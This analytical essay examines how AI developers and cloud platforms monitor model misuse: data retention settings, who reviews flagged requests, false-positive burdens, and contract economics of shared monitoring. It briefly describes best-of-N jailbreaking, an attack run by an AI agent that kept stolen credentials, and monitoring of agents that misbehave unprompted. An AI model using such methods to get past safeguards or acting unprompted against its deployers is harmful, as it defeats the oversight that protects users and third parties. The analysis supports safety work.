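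It is unclear whether Anthropic learns that a Safety Case exists. According to the September announcement, flags go directly to the customer, and Pogorelec mentions no copy for Anthropic. But Anthropic keeps classifier results under its older agreements, and in a section of its documentation headed "Retention regardless of arrangement", it reserves the right to keep flagged text even under zero data retention. That is hard to reconcile with its assurance that neither it nor its cloud partners retain copies once the text has reached the customer's storage. Customers who care about this would need a clear answer in their contracts.

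AWS has since abandoned the June arrangement on Bedrock. Its customers now choose among four modes, which AWS ranks from least to most permissive:

1. "None" means that AWS stores nothing and shares nothing.
2. "Default" follows the rule for each model. AWS may keep text to detect abuse, but the developer does not receive it.
3. "Aws_review" lets AWS keep text and have its own staff review it.
4. "Provider_data_share" survives as a legacy setting. It has the same practical effect as aws_review, because AWS does not currently share content with developers.

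Bedrock rejects requests to Fable 5 and its successors from any account with a setting stricter than aws_review. For Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review whatever the classifiers flag. Anthropic thus requires a review by AWS of text that Anthropic does not receive. For OpenAI's proprietary models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero data retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic for up to 30 days. The programme is due to let them use their own storage and keys for that traffic.

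These arrangements divide the work as follows. The rows for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards assume that the customer has switched on all its options.

| Arrangement | Stores the text | Holds the keys | Runs detection | Receives flags | Human reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | OpenAI, up to 30 days | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, ordinary zero data retention | No one, with narrow exceptions | Not applicable | OpenAI, one interaction at a time | OpenAI | None, except for suspected child abuse images |
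| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Customer | Customer | OpenAI | Customer in full; OpenAI gets category and severity | Customer |
| Fable 5 direct from Anthropic, standard retention | Anthropic, 30 days | Anthropic, or the customer if eligible | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Fable 5 on Bedrock, aws_review | AWS, up to 30 days | AWS | AWS | AWS | AWS |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, direct | Customer | Customer | Anthropic | Customer | Customer |
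| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, Bedrock | Customer | Customer | AWS | Customer | Customer |
| Azure, modified abuse monitoring | No one | Not applicable | Microsoft, in real time | Customer, with the API response | None |

### How well the argument holds up

There is good evidence that serious misuse can span sessions and accounts. Anthropic's September threat report, which Pogorelec summarises, documented an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Anthropic also points to best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until a version gets past the model's safeguards.

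OpenAI also acknowledges the problem, though it had a commercial reason to play it down. Channel Insider reports OpenAI's example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Either question could come from an ordinary system administrator.

However, examples do not show how common the problem is, and neither company has given a figure for the share of serious misuse that only becomes visible across requests. Anthropic has also acted as though the need for records depends on the customer. It gave eligible enterprises zero data retention on Fable 5 for months while it built the new system, presumably because it considered a well-known bank a smaller risk than an unknown start-up. That seems reasonable, but it still carries some risk because thieves also steal enterprise customers' credentials.

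The claim that only stored records reveal such misuse is partly right. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. But that could be much less than a transcript. To catch the scammer with 30 apps, a platform could keep a short numerical summary of each suspicious request, detailed enough to recognise the repeated template, and delete the text. Gogia observes that security products have relied on such derived indicators for a generation. He expects the harder part to be establishing whether an alert is correct.

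Storing full text lets investigators search past requests for signs of misuse they have only just learned about. If they discover a scam script on 20 June, they can search 30 days of stored text for it, back to 21 May. A tally of fraud alarms would not show which requests had used that script. Keeping only flagged traffic, as AWS does for OpenAI's models, has a similar weakness, because AWS will not have kept the requests that looked innocent on their own.

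The claim that only the developer can pool the records is the least convincing, because AWS receives the requests of every Bedrock customer, can keep those sent to Fable 5, and runs the detection. If all 30 apps used Fable 5 on Bedrock under the aws_review setting, AWS could find the scammer without Anthropic. A developer could add a view across several clouds and its own direct sales, but only if every cloud sent it data. The June policy moved in that direction, but AWS has since dropped the arrangement, so neither company has the text needed to connect a scammer's requests on Bedrock to the same person's requests through Anthropic's own API.

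Storage that the customer controls may make pooling even harder. Anthropic describes the new safeguards as monitoring "across time and accounts", which could refer to accounts within one bank or at different companies. If the software examines each customer's storage separately, it would find ten suspicious requests in each of 30 places and, with an alarm threshold of 50 requests, would never create a Safety Case.

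Private Safety Processing might do better, because OpenAI receives a signal from each customer and could compare them. But ten requests would have to be enough to trigger a signal. Even then, OpenAI would have 30 mild fraud alerts and no text to indicate that one person was behind them all.

The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion than the one Anthropic acted on in June. Some company that receives many deployers' traffic has to keep a record of it for a while, but that company doesn't have to be the developer, and the record doesn't always have to include the full text.

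### The case for privacy and the case for retention

Customers object to retention largely because the text is not theirs alone to share. A hospital's prompts may contain patients' records, and a law firm's may contain privileged material. American hospitals need a contract called a business associate agreement with any company that handles health data for them. InfoQ quotes a Bedrock user who had such an agreement with AWS and asked whether Anthropic would provide one too.

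In June the same change meant European companies would have to amend data protection agreements, update their subprocessor lists and reconsider the legal basis for each use. Chris Farris of Securosis added that data held by an American company would be subject to American legal requests. A German practitioner called the requirement "a deal breaker".

Anthropic's internal controls meet some of these objections. By default, Anthropic employees cannot read retained conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can open those that automated systems flag, and each access goes into a log they cannot alter. Anthropic deletes the text after 30 days unless the systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. These measures reduce the danger from a careless or curious employee. However, Anthropic still holds the data, so someone could steal or subpoena it from the company, which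 would not be possible if Anthropic had never stored it.

The developers' safety argument also covers people outside the contract. Victims of fraud or network intrusion have no say in how long a model provider keeps its logs, but they are harmed if it deletes the evidence. A criminal would prefer a service that stores nothing, so OpenAI and Anthropic have good reason to require approval for zero data retention. Monitoring may also benefit customers. Anthropic says that the theft of enterprise credentials is difficult to detect without watching traffic for abnormal behaviour.

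Stored text can also protect innocent users. The licensed tester's conversations may mention the client and the agreed limits of the test, which would give a reviewer reason to hesitate before suspending the account. The reviewer would miss this context if the record contained only a category and a severity, such as "malware" and "high".

The newer systems address much of both cases by letting one party hold the text while another runs the detection. Anthropic does not charge for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but customers who keep the data in their own cloud account pay for the storage. Anthropic's batch service also does not accept new jobs under the arrangement, and its hosted agents do not run.

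The customer must also do the investigating. CBINEWS reports Gogia's view that zero data retention shifts the forensic burden rather than removing it. A bank with a security team can probably handle this work. But if the deployer is the criminal, a flag sent only to the deployer alerts the criminal and no one else.

Smaller businesses may not have the choice. Anthropic offers the safeguards to eligible organisations, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its strongest models. From a safety perspective, this means the developer retains data from the customers it probably knows least about. It also means a small counselling service might have to let another company store its clients' conversations, while a large bank using the same model could store its own records.

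## Who acts on an alert

The company that detects misuse is often not the one best placed to stop it. Outsourced security has the same problem, and clients can choose how much authority to give the provider. According to KPMG's *Beyond meantime metrics*, managed security providers typically report their concerns and let the client decide what to do, while firms that sell "managed detection and response" also contain the threat. A client that wants its provider to disconnect an infected laptop overnight needs to buy the second service.

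The company that runs an AI model can always respond in one way, by refusing to answer. Its other powers differ from the deployer's:

| Response | Deployer | Company that runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | Yes, before sending it on or before showing the answer | Yes |
| Block one end user | Yes, by closing the account | Only if the deployer sends user identifiers |
| Suspend the whole deployer | Not applicable | Yes |
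| Revoke a stolen API key | Yes, and it can switch to a new one | Can cut off the account the key belongs to |
| Contact the end user | Yes | No, it can contact only the deployer |
| Preserve evidence | Identity, payments and any chat history | Prompts and responses, if it keeps them |

A developer whose model runs on another company's cloud can train the model to refuse certain requests, but it has to ask the cloud platform to act against a particular customer.

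OpenAI has much more power over ChatGPT users than over a deployer's users. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company may disable a ChatGPT user's account, ban the same person's other accounts and try to stop new ones. It also hears appeals and refers some cases to the police. If a student uses a tutoring app to write malware, OpenAI doesn't know who the student is. Only the tutoring company can close the account, email the student or phone a parent.

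The order of these steps matters too. A tutoring company that deletes the account first may destroy the chat history and payment details that an investigator would need. Speed matters more when a thief has stolen an API key. OpenAI advises deployers to revoke a compromised key promptly and replace it, which causes an honest deployer little trouble.

### How user identifiers change OpenAI's response

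OpenAI introduced checks for dangerous biology and chemistry requests with GPT-5. For a deployer that sends no user identifiers, OpenAI describes the process as follows:

1. Classifiers sort each request by level of risk.
2. If the deployer's requests repeatedly reach a high level, OpenAI returns an error and emails a warning.
3. If the requests continue past a stated period, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the whole organisation's access to the model.

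Suppose the tutoring app has 20,000 students and one of them keeps asking how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The company has about a week to find that student in its own records. If it fails, all 20,000 students lose their tutor.

Identifiers let OpenAI act on the student first. It may hold back the student's answers while it runs further checks. If an answer fails a check, the student sees none of it. If OpenAI is highly confident that the student has broken its rules, it blocks the student's identifier, and every later request with that identifier returns an error, while other students notice no change.

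The block depends on the deployer's help. If the app hashes email addresses, a student who registers with a new address gets a new identifier, so OpenAI asks deployers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Deployers also have to send the identifier separately with each session and each type of API. A tutoring company that adds a voice tutor and forgets this step would have identifiers only for its students' typed questions. Even a deployer that does everything right can lose access for the whole organisation if violations recur.

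Mistaken blocks are hard to correct because OpenAI cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. If OpenAI blocked a biology student by mistake, the deployer could restore the student's access by issuing a new identifier, but to OpenAI this would look the same as the evasion it asks deployers to prevent.

The cybersecurity checks, which apply to models that OpenAI rates as High or Critical for cybersecurity under its own risk framework, are more forgiving. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* says that suspicious activity above a threshold can lead OpenAI to revoke access temporarily. The whole organisation may lose access unless its requests include user identifiers, in which case OpenAI may suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. A deployer that thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can ask support to restore access before "the 7-day period ends", so a cybersecurity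 restriction lasts seven days. In the biology checks, seven days is how long a deployer usually has to stop the requests before the restriction begins.

For deployers with zero data retention, OpenAI also blocks individual requests that its classifiers flag as suspicious, presumably because it will have no text to examine later. The error can arrive while an answer is streaming, so the user may see only part of the answer before the error. A deployer that chose zero data retention for privacy has to design its product to handle this.

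### Notices, appeals and gateways

A deployer can have OpenAI's notices sent straight to the software it uses for investigations. Each notice arrives as a short record, which OpenAI calls a safety case. OpenAI's *Safety*, a reference page for programmers, lists its fields as an identifier, a time, whether the notice is a warning or a deactivation, and a reason, which may be blank. If the reason is blank, the tutoring company knows which student to look at but not what the student did, so it has to search its own chat history, if it has one.

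The activity that triggered an alert may also continue after the deployer receives it. OpenAI separately monitors for AI agents that misbehave without a user asking them to, and can send alerts about them to a deployer's server. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains that for some types of request, the deployer gets the alert but the agent keeps working. A deployer that assumed OpenAI had paused the agent would lose time in which it could have paused the agent itself.

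OpenAI asks customers who appeal to supply the exact safety message, the model, the time, a short description of the task and, if they have it, the request ID. A student using an app would normally not know which model answered, let alone the request ID, so the deployer has to appeal on the student's behalf. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a programmer complained that the reply to an appeal identified neither the prompt that had caused a warning nor the relevant part of the policy. This is one person's experience, but a deployer that received such a reply would not know what to tell its user.

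Security professionals can reduce mistaken blocks by applying in advance for OpenAI's Trusted Access. This suits a security firm whose own staff test clients' networks. It is less useful to a company that sells a security product, because in managed workspaces the approval covers only internal users and the company cannot extend it to customers.

Gateways slightly complicate the use of identifiers. Vercel's gateway forwards them to each provider, but one of its interfaces cuts them to 64 characters. Two users whose identifiers differ only after the 64th character would look like the same person, so blocking one would block both. A deployer should also check whether its gateway treats a block as an ordinary failure. If it does, the gateway could send a blocked user's request to another developer's model, which might answer it.

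### Amazon's enquiry before suspension

AWS may email questions to a Bedrock customer first, then suspend the customer if it has broken the rules or doesn't reply. Asking first works well for the licensed security tester, whose employer can produce the client's written permission before anyone loses access. It works badly when the deployer is a criminal, because the questions give them time to prepare a story.

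The penalty AWS describes also applies to the customer, which can lose access to a single model or to all of Bedrock. A tutoring company that doesn't read AWS's emails could lose access because of one student, even if it sends user identifiers with every request. OpenAI's procedure is better for the other students, but AWS's gives the deployer more opportunity to explain.

AWS does not always ask first. If it detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, it may block the request immediately.

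### Nine true flags and a thousand false ones

Whoever reviews flags will spend most of the time on innocent people, even with a good detector. Suppose that a cloud platform handles a million sessions in a month, and ten of them involve serious misuse. Its detector catches 90% of serious misuse and wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent sessions. (All these figures are invented.) It then produces:

- 9 true flags, which are 90% of 10
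- about 1,000 false flags, which are 0.1% of 999,990

Fewer than one in a hundred flags is correct. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 1,009 takes 168 hours, which is a week of full-time work for more than four people. If the platform blocked every flagged user without review, it would block about 1,000 innocent people along with the nine who are misusing the model.

The platform could raise the detector's threshold for flagging. If this cut false flags to 100 and the share of misuse caught to 60%, reviewers would have fewer flags to check that week, but the detector would miss four of the ten misusers instead of one.

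Context from deployers can reduce the work without this drawback. A security firm knows which users are licensed testers, and a publisher knows which are novelists. If deployers could correctly explain 900 of the 1,000 false flags, 100 false flags and nine true ones would remain, so about one in twelve would be true.

But deployers would have trouble learning what real misuse looks like. If 1,000 deployers each had 1,000 of those sessions, the average deployer would receive one flag a month and a true one about every nine years. Someone who has correctly dismissed a hundred flags in a row will be tempted to dismiss the next one without reading it. The platform's reviewers would see nine real cases every month, so they would get better at recognising misuse, but they would still know little about the users.

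### What security teams report

Studies of security operations centres show how this division of knowledge works. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven centres, five of which were outsourced. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools frequently raised false alarms, and two disagreed. One respondent estimated that 1 in 100 alerts was a real threat, and another estimated 50 in 200. The 99% in the title comes from a lead analyst at an outsourced centre.

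The interviews suggested that most of these alarms were not software errors. Alahmadi and colleagues distinguish false alarms, in which nothing relevant happened, from "benign triggers", in which the software correctly detected something that had a legitimate explanation. One client sold a product whose name included "drop table", a database command that attackers use to delete data, so each sale set off an alarm. Knowing what the client sold would have helped, and a better detector might have too.

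Many flags on AI models are probably benign triggers too. A classifier that flags the licensed tester's prompts as attack code has identified the code correctly. The only error is treating the tester as unauthorized, and the prompts may not show whether the tester has permission.

By contrast, *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) reports interviews with 18 analysts and managers, 15 of whom said that false positives were not a major problem. Most of the interviewees (13 of the 18) worked in-house, where it is easier to adjust the rules for one familiar network. They all corrected false positives by hand as they came up, and one manager warned that removing too many would mean missing real attacks. Their most common complaint, raised by 71% of analysts and 60% of managers, was that they could not see enough of the network and its devices. The two studies differ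 on how much false alarms matter, but both found that missing context is a problem.

Both studies also found difficulties when an outside team hands an alert to a client. An analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that outsourced centres have no authority to shut down a client's communications. Others described pressure to report anything suspicious so as not to look incompetent or risk a fine, which protects the contractor but leaves the client to sort through the alerts. In the interviews by Kokulu and colleagues, three of the five people at outsourced centres described something that slowed their response, while 10 of the 13 in-house staff reported fast responses with no such problem. One outsourced analyst said that the first response was fast but that the final fix depended on the customer. Five people are too few to establish a general rule, but it is plausible that this dependence slows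 outsourced teams.

Clients can also fail to use what they receive. For the master's thesis *Outsourced incident management services*, Reyes (2015) interviewed six large managed security providers, one emerging provider and an independent expert. The interviewees described clients that kept no useful logs, had not decided who would do what in an incident, or hired several contractors whose tasks overlapped. One provider helped its less experienced clients set up a security team before they could benefit from its service. Reyes did not interview any clients, who might have blamed the providers.

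In-house reviewers may still lack the context they need. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that the security team had spent time investigating a surge of unusual network traffic caused by a new security tool. Nobody had told them about the tool, although the networking team sat beside them. A deployer's security staff could similarly be unaware that the marketing department had started using a model to write thousands of emails.

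AI reviewers have the same difficulty. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 practitioners at 17 organisations, 15 working in-house and ten for managed services. One manager's AI system kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft, because both involve large encrypted transfers at night. The interviews record opinions and experiences, some of them from early 2025, and newer models are more capable. But participants put much of the blame on organisations that had not given the models the right data, and even a more intelligent model would need to be told about the backups. Microsoft's AI reviewers on Azure likewise need information about a customer's normal activity when they read its flagged prompts.

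### Should the party that knows the user review the flag?

These findings show that the deployer should supply the context for a flag, since most flags are false and the deployer can explain them fastest. They don't show that the deployer should also review the flags, because a different company could use that context to make the decision. AWS, for example, asks a customer for an explanation and then decides whether to suspend the customer.

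The rule fails when the deployer is dishonest. The seller of a romance scam bot will mark every flag as a false alarm. The company that runs the model has to review such flags itself and should ask for details it can check. *LLMs, You Can Evaluate It!* (2026), a study of reports by security operations centres, criticises analysts who dismiss an alert with general statements such as "this poses no issue" without explaining how the system is used. For the licensed tester, a useful explanation would include the client's name, the dates of the test and a copy of the permission. A criminal could forge these details, but that takes work, and the reviewer can still check them.

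It is harder to decide who should act on alerts about insiders. If a bank employee uses the company's AI tool to prepare a fraud, the bank can investigate much better than an outside reviewer. It can check what the employee was supposed to be working on, interview colleagues and suspend the employee's access to its other systems. Anthropic notes that enterprises have long monitored their own staff for this kind of risk. But the alert must not go to the person who caused it. An administrator who manages the bank's AI account might also receive its safety alerts, and could close one about their own activity. Sending each alert to a second department as well, such as compliance, would make it harder for the administrator to do this.

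Security operations centres can run around the clock with hundreds of operators (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026, *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*), but a firm with two founders and no security staff cannot. The founders may be asleep when a thief starts using their key, and they may not know whether a question about a pathogen is dangerous. They might, however, know all 30 of their customers by name. If so, they can answer "Do you recognise this user?" better than anyone else, but another company needs to assess the content and be able to act overnight.

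Large regulated firms are in a stronger position, and they have good reason not to leave review to the developer. Many of the customers that Anthropic consulted said the person reading a flag "needs to be one of their own". Rules restrict who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug-safety reports, and these firms already have staff with the training and clearance to handle them. An outside reviewer might also be unable to see the records needed to judge the flag. Alahmadi and colleagues found an example in government work, where an analyst could be responsible for a client's alarms but lack the clearance to see its network diagrams.

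Anthropic accepted this argument when it designed Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which send flags to the customer. The argument is convincing for a bank with a security department and outside regulators, but it does not apply to every deployer. Even a bank's reviewers may see too few real cases to recognise an unfamiliar one. When a flag puzzles them, the bank could send the developer a description with the confidential details removed.

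The company running the model need not wait for these reviews if it can pause a user's access and restore it later. One in-house analyst told Thurner and colleagues that responding late was riskier than locking an account by mistake, because an administrator could unlock it the next day. Another participant, at a managed service, considered automated action too risky. Acting before review is much easier to justify for a temporary pause on one user than for suspending a whole deployer, which could interrupt a hospital's work. It also requires a way to undo the pause, so OpenAI's biology blocks would need a way to unblock an identifier.

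## Why two parties that share monitoring may both do too little

A deployer may be able to explain a flag in minutes, and the company that runs the model may be able to act on it overnight. But both have to pay people to do this, so each might prefer to leave it to the other. Economists call it moral hazard when someone bears only part of a loss and nobody can check how hard they tried to prevent it. For example, a driver whose insurance covers everything may stop locking the car. Double moral hazard arises when two parties' efforts both matter and neither can observe the other's. A tutoring company that deploys an OpenAI model can't tell how hard OpenAI looks for malware requests, and OpenAI can't tell whether anyone at the company reads its warnings.

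Economists have studied this problem in outsourced security, where a client and a managed security provider protect the client's systems together. Their models are a good place to start, although AI misuse and security breaches harm different parties.

### A model of shared effort

Hui, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Bilateral Liability-Based Contracts in Information Security Outsourcing*, model one client and one provider. Each chooses a level of effort between 0 and 1. More effort by either makes a breach less likely, but effort costs money. The client loses the value of its system if a breach occurs. Events happen in this order:

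1. The provider offers a contract with a price and a rule for compensating the client after a breach.
2. The client accepts, or protects its system alone.
3. Each party chooses its effort without knowing the other's.
4. If a breach occurs, the provider pays whatever the rule requires.

The price doesn't affect anyone's effort, because the client pays the same amount however hard either party works. The provider has no competitors in this model, so it can raise the price until the client is barely better off than it would be alone. The provider therefore keeps the whole gain from a better contract and wants to offer the best one it can. Even so, it may be unable to write a contract that makes both parties work hard enough.

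Here is an invented example. A breach costs the client 100. If the client's effort is x and the provider's is y, the probability of a breach is 0.5 − 0.2x − 0.2y. The client's effort costs 10x² and the provider's costs 10y². The total cost to both of them is the expected loss plus the two efforts:

100(0.5 − 0.2x − 0.2y) + 10x² + 10y²

If neither party makes any effort, the expected loss plus the cost of effort totals 50. Full effort by the client costs 10 and reduces the expected loss by 20, so it is worthwhile, and the same is true of the provider. When both make full effort (x = y = 1), the probability of a breach is 0.1 and the expected loss is 10. Adding the 20 spent on effort gives a total of 30, the lowest possible.

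### Three ways to compensate the client

The simplest contract is loss-based, meaning the provider pays a fixed share of any loss. If it pays half, its effort saves it only 10y, because the other half of the benefit goes to the client, but the effort still costs it 10y². The provider therefore chooses y = 0.5. The client is in the same position and chooses x = 0.5, so the total cost is 35.

Changing the share doesn't make a breach less likely. If the provider pays 80% of the loss, it chooses an effort of 0.8 and the client chooses 0.2. The two efforts add up to 1 whatever the share, so the probability of a breach stays at 0.3. An even split has the lowest total cost because each additional unit of effort costs a party more than the one before. Hui and colleagues prove more generally that if both parties ought to contribute, no fixed share can make both do the right amount, because each would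 have to bear the whole loss.

The second contract, variable liability, pays a careful client more per breach. It resembles comparative negligence, under which a court reduces a victim's damages in proportion to the victim's own fault. The provider pays a fraction of the loss equal to the breach probability under the best efforts divided by the breach probability given the client's actual effort. If the client makes full effort, this fraction is 0.1/0.1, or 100%. At x = 0.5 it is 0.1/0.2, or 50%, and at x = 0 it is about 33%. A client that makes less effort suffers more breaches but recovers less from each, so its expected compensation is always 10. Because it bears any extra loss itself, it chooses full effort. The provider then expects to pay the full loss from a breach, so it also makes full effort.

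Under the third contract, the provider pays the entire loss if the client's effort reached a threshold of 1, and nothing otherwise. This follows contributory negligence, a harsher rule under which a victim who is partly at fault gets nothing. A client that reaches the threshold spends 10 on effort and recovers any loss. If it stops just short, it spends almost as much and also bears an expected loss of about 10. The client therefore chooses an effort of 1, the provider does too, and the total returns to 30.

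| Contract | Client's effort | Provider's effort | Breach probability | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider pays nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 40 |
| Provider pays half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 35 |
| Provider always pays in full | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 40 |
| Variable liability | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 30 |
| Full payment if the client's effort reaches 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 30 |
| The same threshold, with payment capped at 20 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.26 | 36.4 |

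For an AI deployer, a threshold might be sending a user identifier with every request and answering every warning within a day. The developer can check the identifiers as they arrive and the answers afterwards, without auditing everything the deployer does.

### Audits that make mistakes

Both of the better contracts require someone to determine, after a breach, how much effort the client made. This can be difficult because an attacker may have deleted the logs, or an auditor working from a checklist may miss work that isn't on it. Hui and colleagues therefore consider an auditor who may understate the client's effort but never overstates it.

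The threshold contract can still work when the auditor makes errors, if the provider lowers the threshold by the largest possible error. Suppose the auditor's estimate of the client's effort can be up to 0.3 too low, and the provider sets the threshold at 0.7. A client that makes full effort always passes. A client that makes an effort of only 0.85 saves about 2.8 but loses 6.5 on average because it fails the audit half the time. In this example, the method works as long as the largest error is below 0.5. With larger errors, the client can reduce its effort a little and still have a good chance of passing.

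Measurement errors almost always make variable liability inefficient, because every error changes the payment. Hui and colleagues conclude that the threshold is better when audits are unreliable. It is also simpler to use, which may help explain why it was common in the security contracts they surveyed.

Records of AI monitoring could also easily overstate a deployer's effort. A deployer might mark every flag as "reviewed" without reading any of them. An auditor would find perfect records, and the deployer would meet the threshold without doing the work. A developer could guard against this by sending a few test flags with known right answers.

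### Limits on what the provider will pay

A threshold contract makes the provider liable for the whole loss. In practice, providers often refuse this liability. Some could not afford it, and unlimited cover can cost more than clients will pay. According to Hui and colleagues, many providers cap their liability at a year's fees or less.

If the provider in the example pays at most 20, its effort saves it only 4y, so it chooses y = 0.2. The client still makes full effort, but the total rises to 36.4. If the provider instead paid a fixed 20% of the loss, with no threshold, it would also choose 0.2, the client would choose 0.8, and the total would be 36.8. That is only 0.4 higher, so this cap eliminates nearly all of the threshold's benefit.

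Hui and colleagues show that none of the contracts they consider achieves the best outcome when liability is capped. This is a serious problem for AI. A tutoring company might pay a developer $20,000 a year, while a single fraud run through its app could cost the victims millions. If the developer's liability is limited to the fees, this customer's business gives it little financial reason to prevent that fraud.

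### When one party's work depends on the other's

In the example, the usefulness of each party's effort doesn't depend on what the other does, but Hui and colleagues also consider efforts that interact. Two filters that check the same emails are substitutes, because the better the first one is, the less the second one adds. When efforts are substitutes and the share is fixed, both parties often invest too little, and a party that is worse at the work cuts back more. A deployer that knows the developer already filters every prompt may see little reason to pay for its own filter.

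Efforts can also be complements, so that each is worth more when the other party works hard. In one version of the model, protection depends on the product of the two efforts. The best fixed share is then always half, and under it each party makes half the effort that would be best. Because half times half is a quarter, protection falls to a quarter of its best level.

Finding the student who builds a phishing kit through three accounts is a problem of this sort, because the platform's text and the deployer's payment records each reveal little on their own. If each company searches only half of the records it should, they may hold both pieces of evidence in only a quarter of cases. Variable and threshold contracts still produce the best outcome in all these versions, as long as the provider can pay in full.

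### Refunds, charities and other clients

Hui and colleagues built on *Contracting Information Security in the Presence of Double Moral Hazard* (Lee, Geng and Raghunathan, 2013), which proved that refunds, the normal arrangement in the industry, cannot solve the problem. Both parties would make full effort only if each stood to lose the full 100. A refund takes from the provider exactly what it gives to the client, so it can only divide a single loss of 100 between them.

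Lee and colleagues find that payments to an outside party don't solve the problem either, and the example suggests why. If the client bears its own loss of 100 after a breach and the provider pays 100 to a charity, both choose full effort. But with a breach probability of 0.1, together they expect to give 10 to the charity on top of their other costs of 30, for a total of 40. They would rather split the loss evenly and pay a total of 35.

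The solution of Lee and colleagues keeps the money among the people who sign the contract. It requires a provider with at least two clients. Suppose these are a bank and a retailer, and someone breaches the bank. The bank gets nothing, and the provider pays 100 to the retailer. If someone breaches the retailer, the provider pays the bank. Each client bears its own loss, and the provider loses 100 from every breach, so all three have reason to make full effort. The provider can recover its expected payments by charging higher fees, because each client expects to receive some of the money. (The exact payments also depend on how much one client's security affects the others'.)

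A model developer with thousands of deployers easily meets the requirement for two clients. But a deployer that noticed a scam on a competitor's app would have a reason to say nothing, because it would be paid if the scam succeeded. Hui and colleagues found no security contracts of this kind in use and think they would be hard to negotiate. They also show that a cap on payments generally harms these contracts more than threshold contracts, because the client's own compensation no longer depends on its effort. In the simple example, both give 36.4.

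### The contractor who would rather not look

All of these contracts rely on everyone knowing when a breach has happened, but often they don't, and finding out takes work. *Outsourcing Information Security* (Cezar, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2014) studies a client that hires one provider both to prevent breaches and to detect them. It finds that this gives the provider a significant disincentive to detect breaches, because each one it finds is evidence that its prevention failed.

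Suppose there is a 10% chance of a breach, and the provider pays a penalty of 50 for each one it finds. Careful detection costs 1 and finds 90% of breaches. Careless detection costs nothing and finds 30%. The provider's expected penalty is 4.5 if it is careful and 1.5 if it is careless. Being careful therefore costs it 3 more in expected penalties, plus 1 for the detection itself.

People inside a company can face the same temptation. The security blog Shostack + Friends (2006) describes an employee who loses a year-end bonus when a colleague finds a breach two weeks before the end of the year. The employee wishes the colleague had waited until January.

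The client could hire one firm for prevention and another for detection. Cezar and colleagues find that this reduces the disincentive but creates other conflicts between the client and the two firms. Splitting the work also loses the benefit of doing both jobs together, since a firm that sees how attackers got in knows what to fix. The result may be worse than with a single firm. Cezar and colleagues propose a new contract that does better than either arrangement.

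Larger penalties for missed breaches might also help. In the example, suppose outsiders eventually discover half of the breaches that the provider missed, and the provider must then pay 150. Its expected penalty is 5.25 with careful detection and 6.75 with careless detection, so it gains by spending 1 to be careful. This works only if outsiders have a realistic chance of finding what the provider missed.

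A model developer resembles the single provider. It trains the model to refuse harmful requests, builds the classifiers, and then looks for cases where these safeguards failed. Each failure it finds may lead to repairs, awkward questions from customers and bad press. Outsiders will miss many of the failures. For example, the victim of a well-written scam email can't tell whether a model wrote it, let alone which one.

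But a developer also learns from its failures and needs examples of real misuse to train better classifiers. Anthropic has repeatedly published accounts of criminals using its model, which a company that only feared discovery would not do. However, Anthropic chooses which cases to publish, and nobody outside the company knows how many it missed, which weakens these reports as evidence.

Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock currently separates the two jobs in part, since Anthropic trains the model while AWS runs detection and reviews the flags. A failure of Anthropic's safeguards should embarrass AWS less than Anthropic, though AWS still earns money from selling the model. The drawback is the one Cezar and colleagues describe: Anthropic, which would have to improve the model, doesn't receive the text that shows how someone got past its safeguards.

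### Misuse mostly harms outsiders

Misuse monitoring differs most from outsourced security in who suffers the loss. In Hui and colleagues' model, the client suffers it, so at least one party to the contract cares about all of it. When someone uses a chatbot to defraud pensioners, the pensioners suffer most of the loss, and they have no contract with either company.

Return to the example, but let the breach be an episode of serious misuse that still does 100 of harm. The developer and the deployer together bear 40 of this in staff time, refunds and lost customers. Strangers bear the other 60. Suppose the two companies can write a perfect contract and check each other's work at no cost. They would choose the efforts that minimise their own joint costs:

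| | Both efforts at 0.4 | Both efforts at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of effort | 3.2 | 20 |
| Expected loss to the two companies | 13.6 | 4 |
| Total for the two companies | 16.8 | 24 |
| Expected loss to strangers | 20.4 | 6 |
| Total for everyone | 37.2 | 30 |

The companies prefer 0.4, which saves them 7.2 together but costs strangers 14.4. Neither company is cheating the other, so no improvement in their contract would change the result. If they also had the double moral hazard problem and split their losses evenly, each would choose 0.2 and the total would be 42.8. A better contract can reduce that total to 37.2, but reducing it further to 30 requires something that makes the companies take account of harm to strangers.

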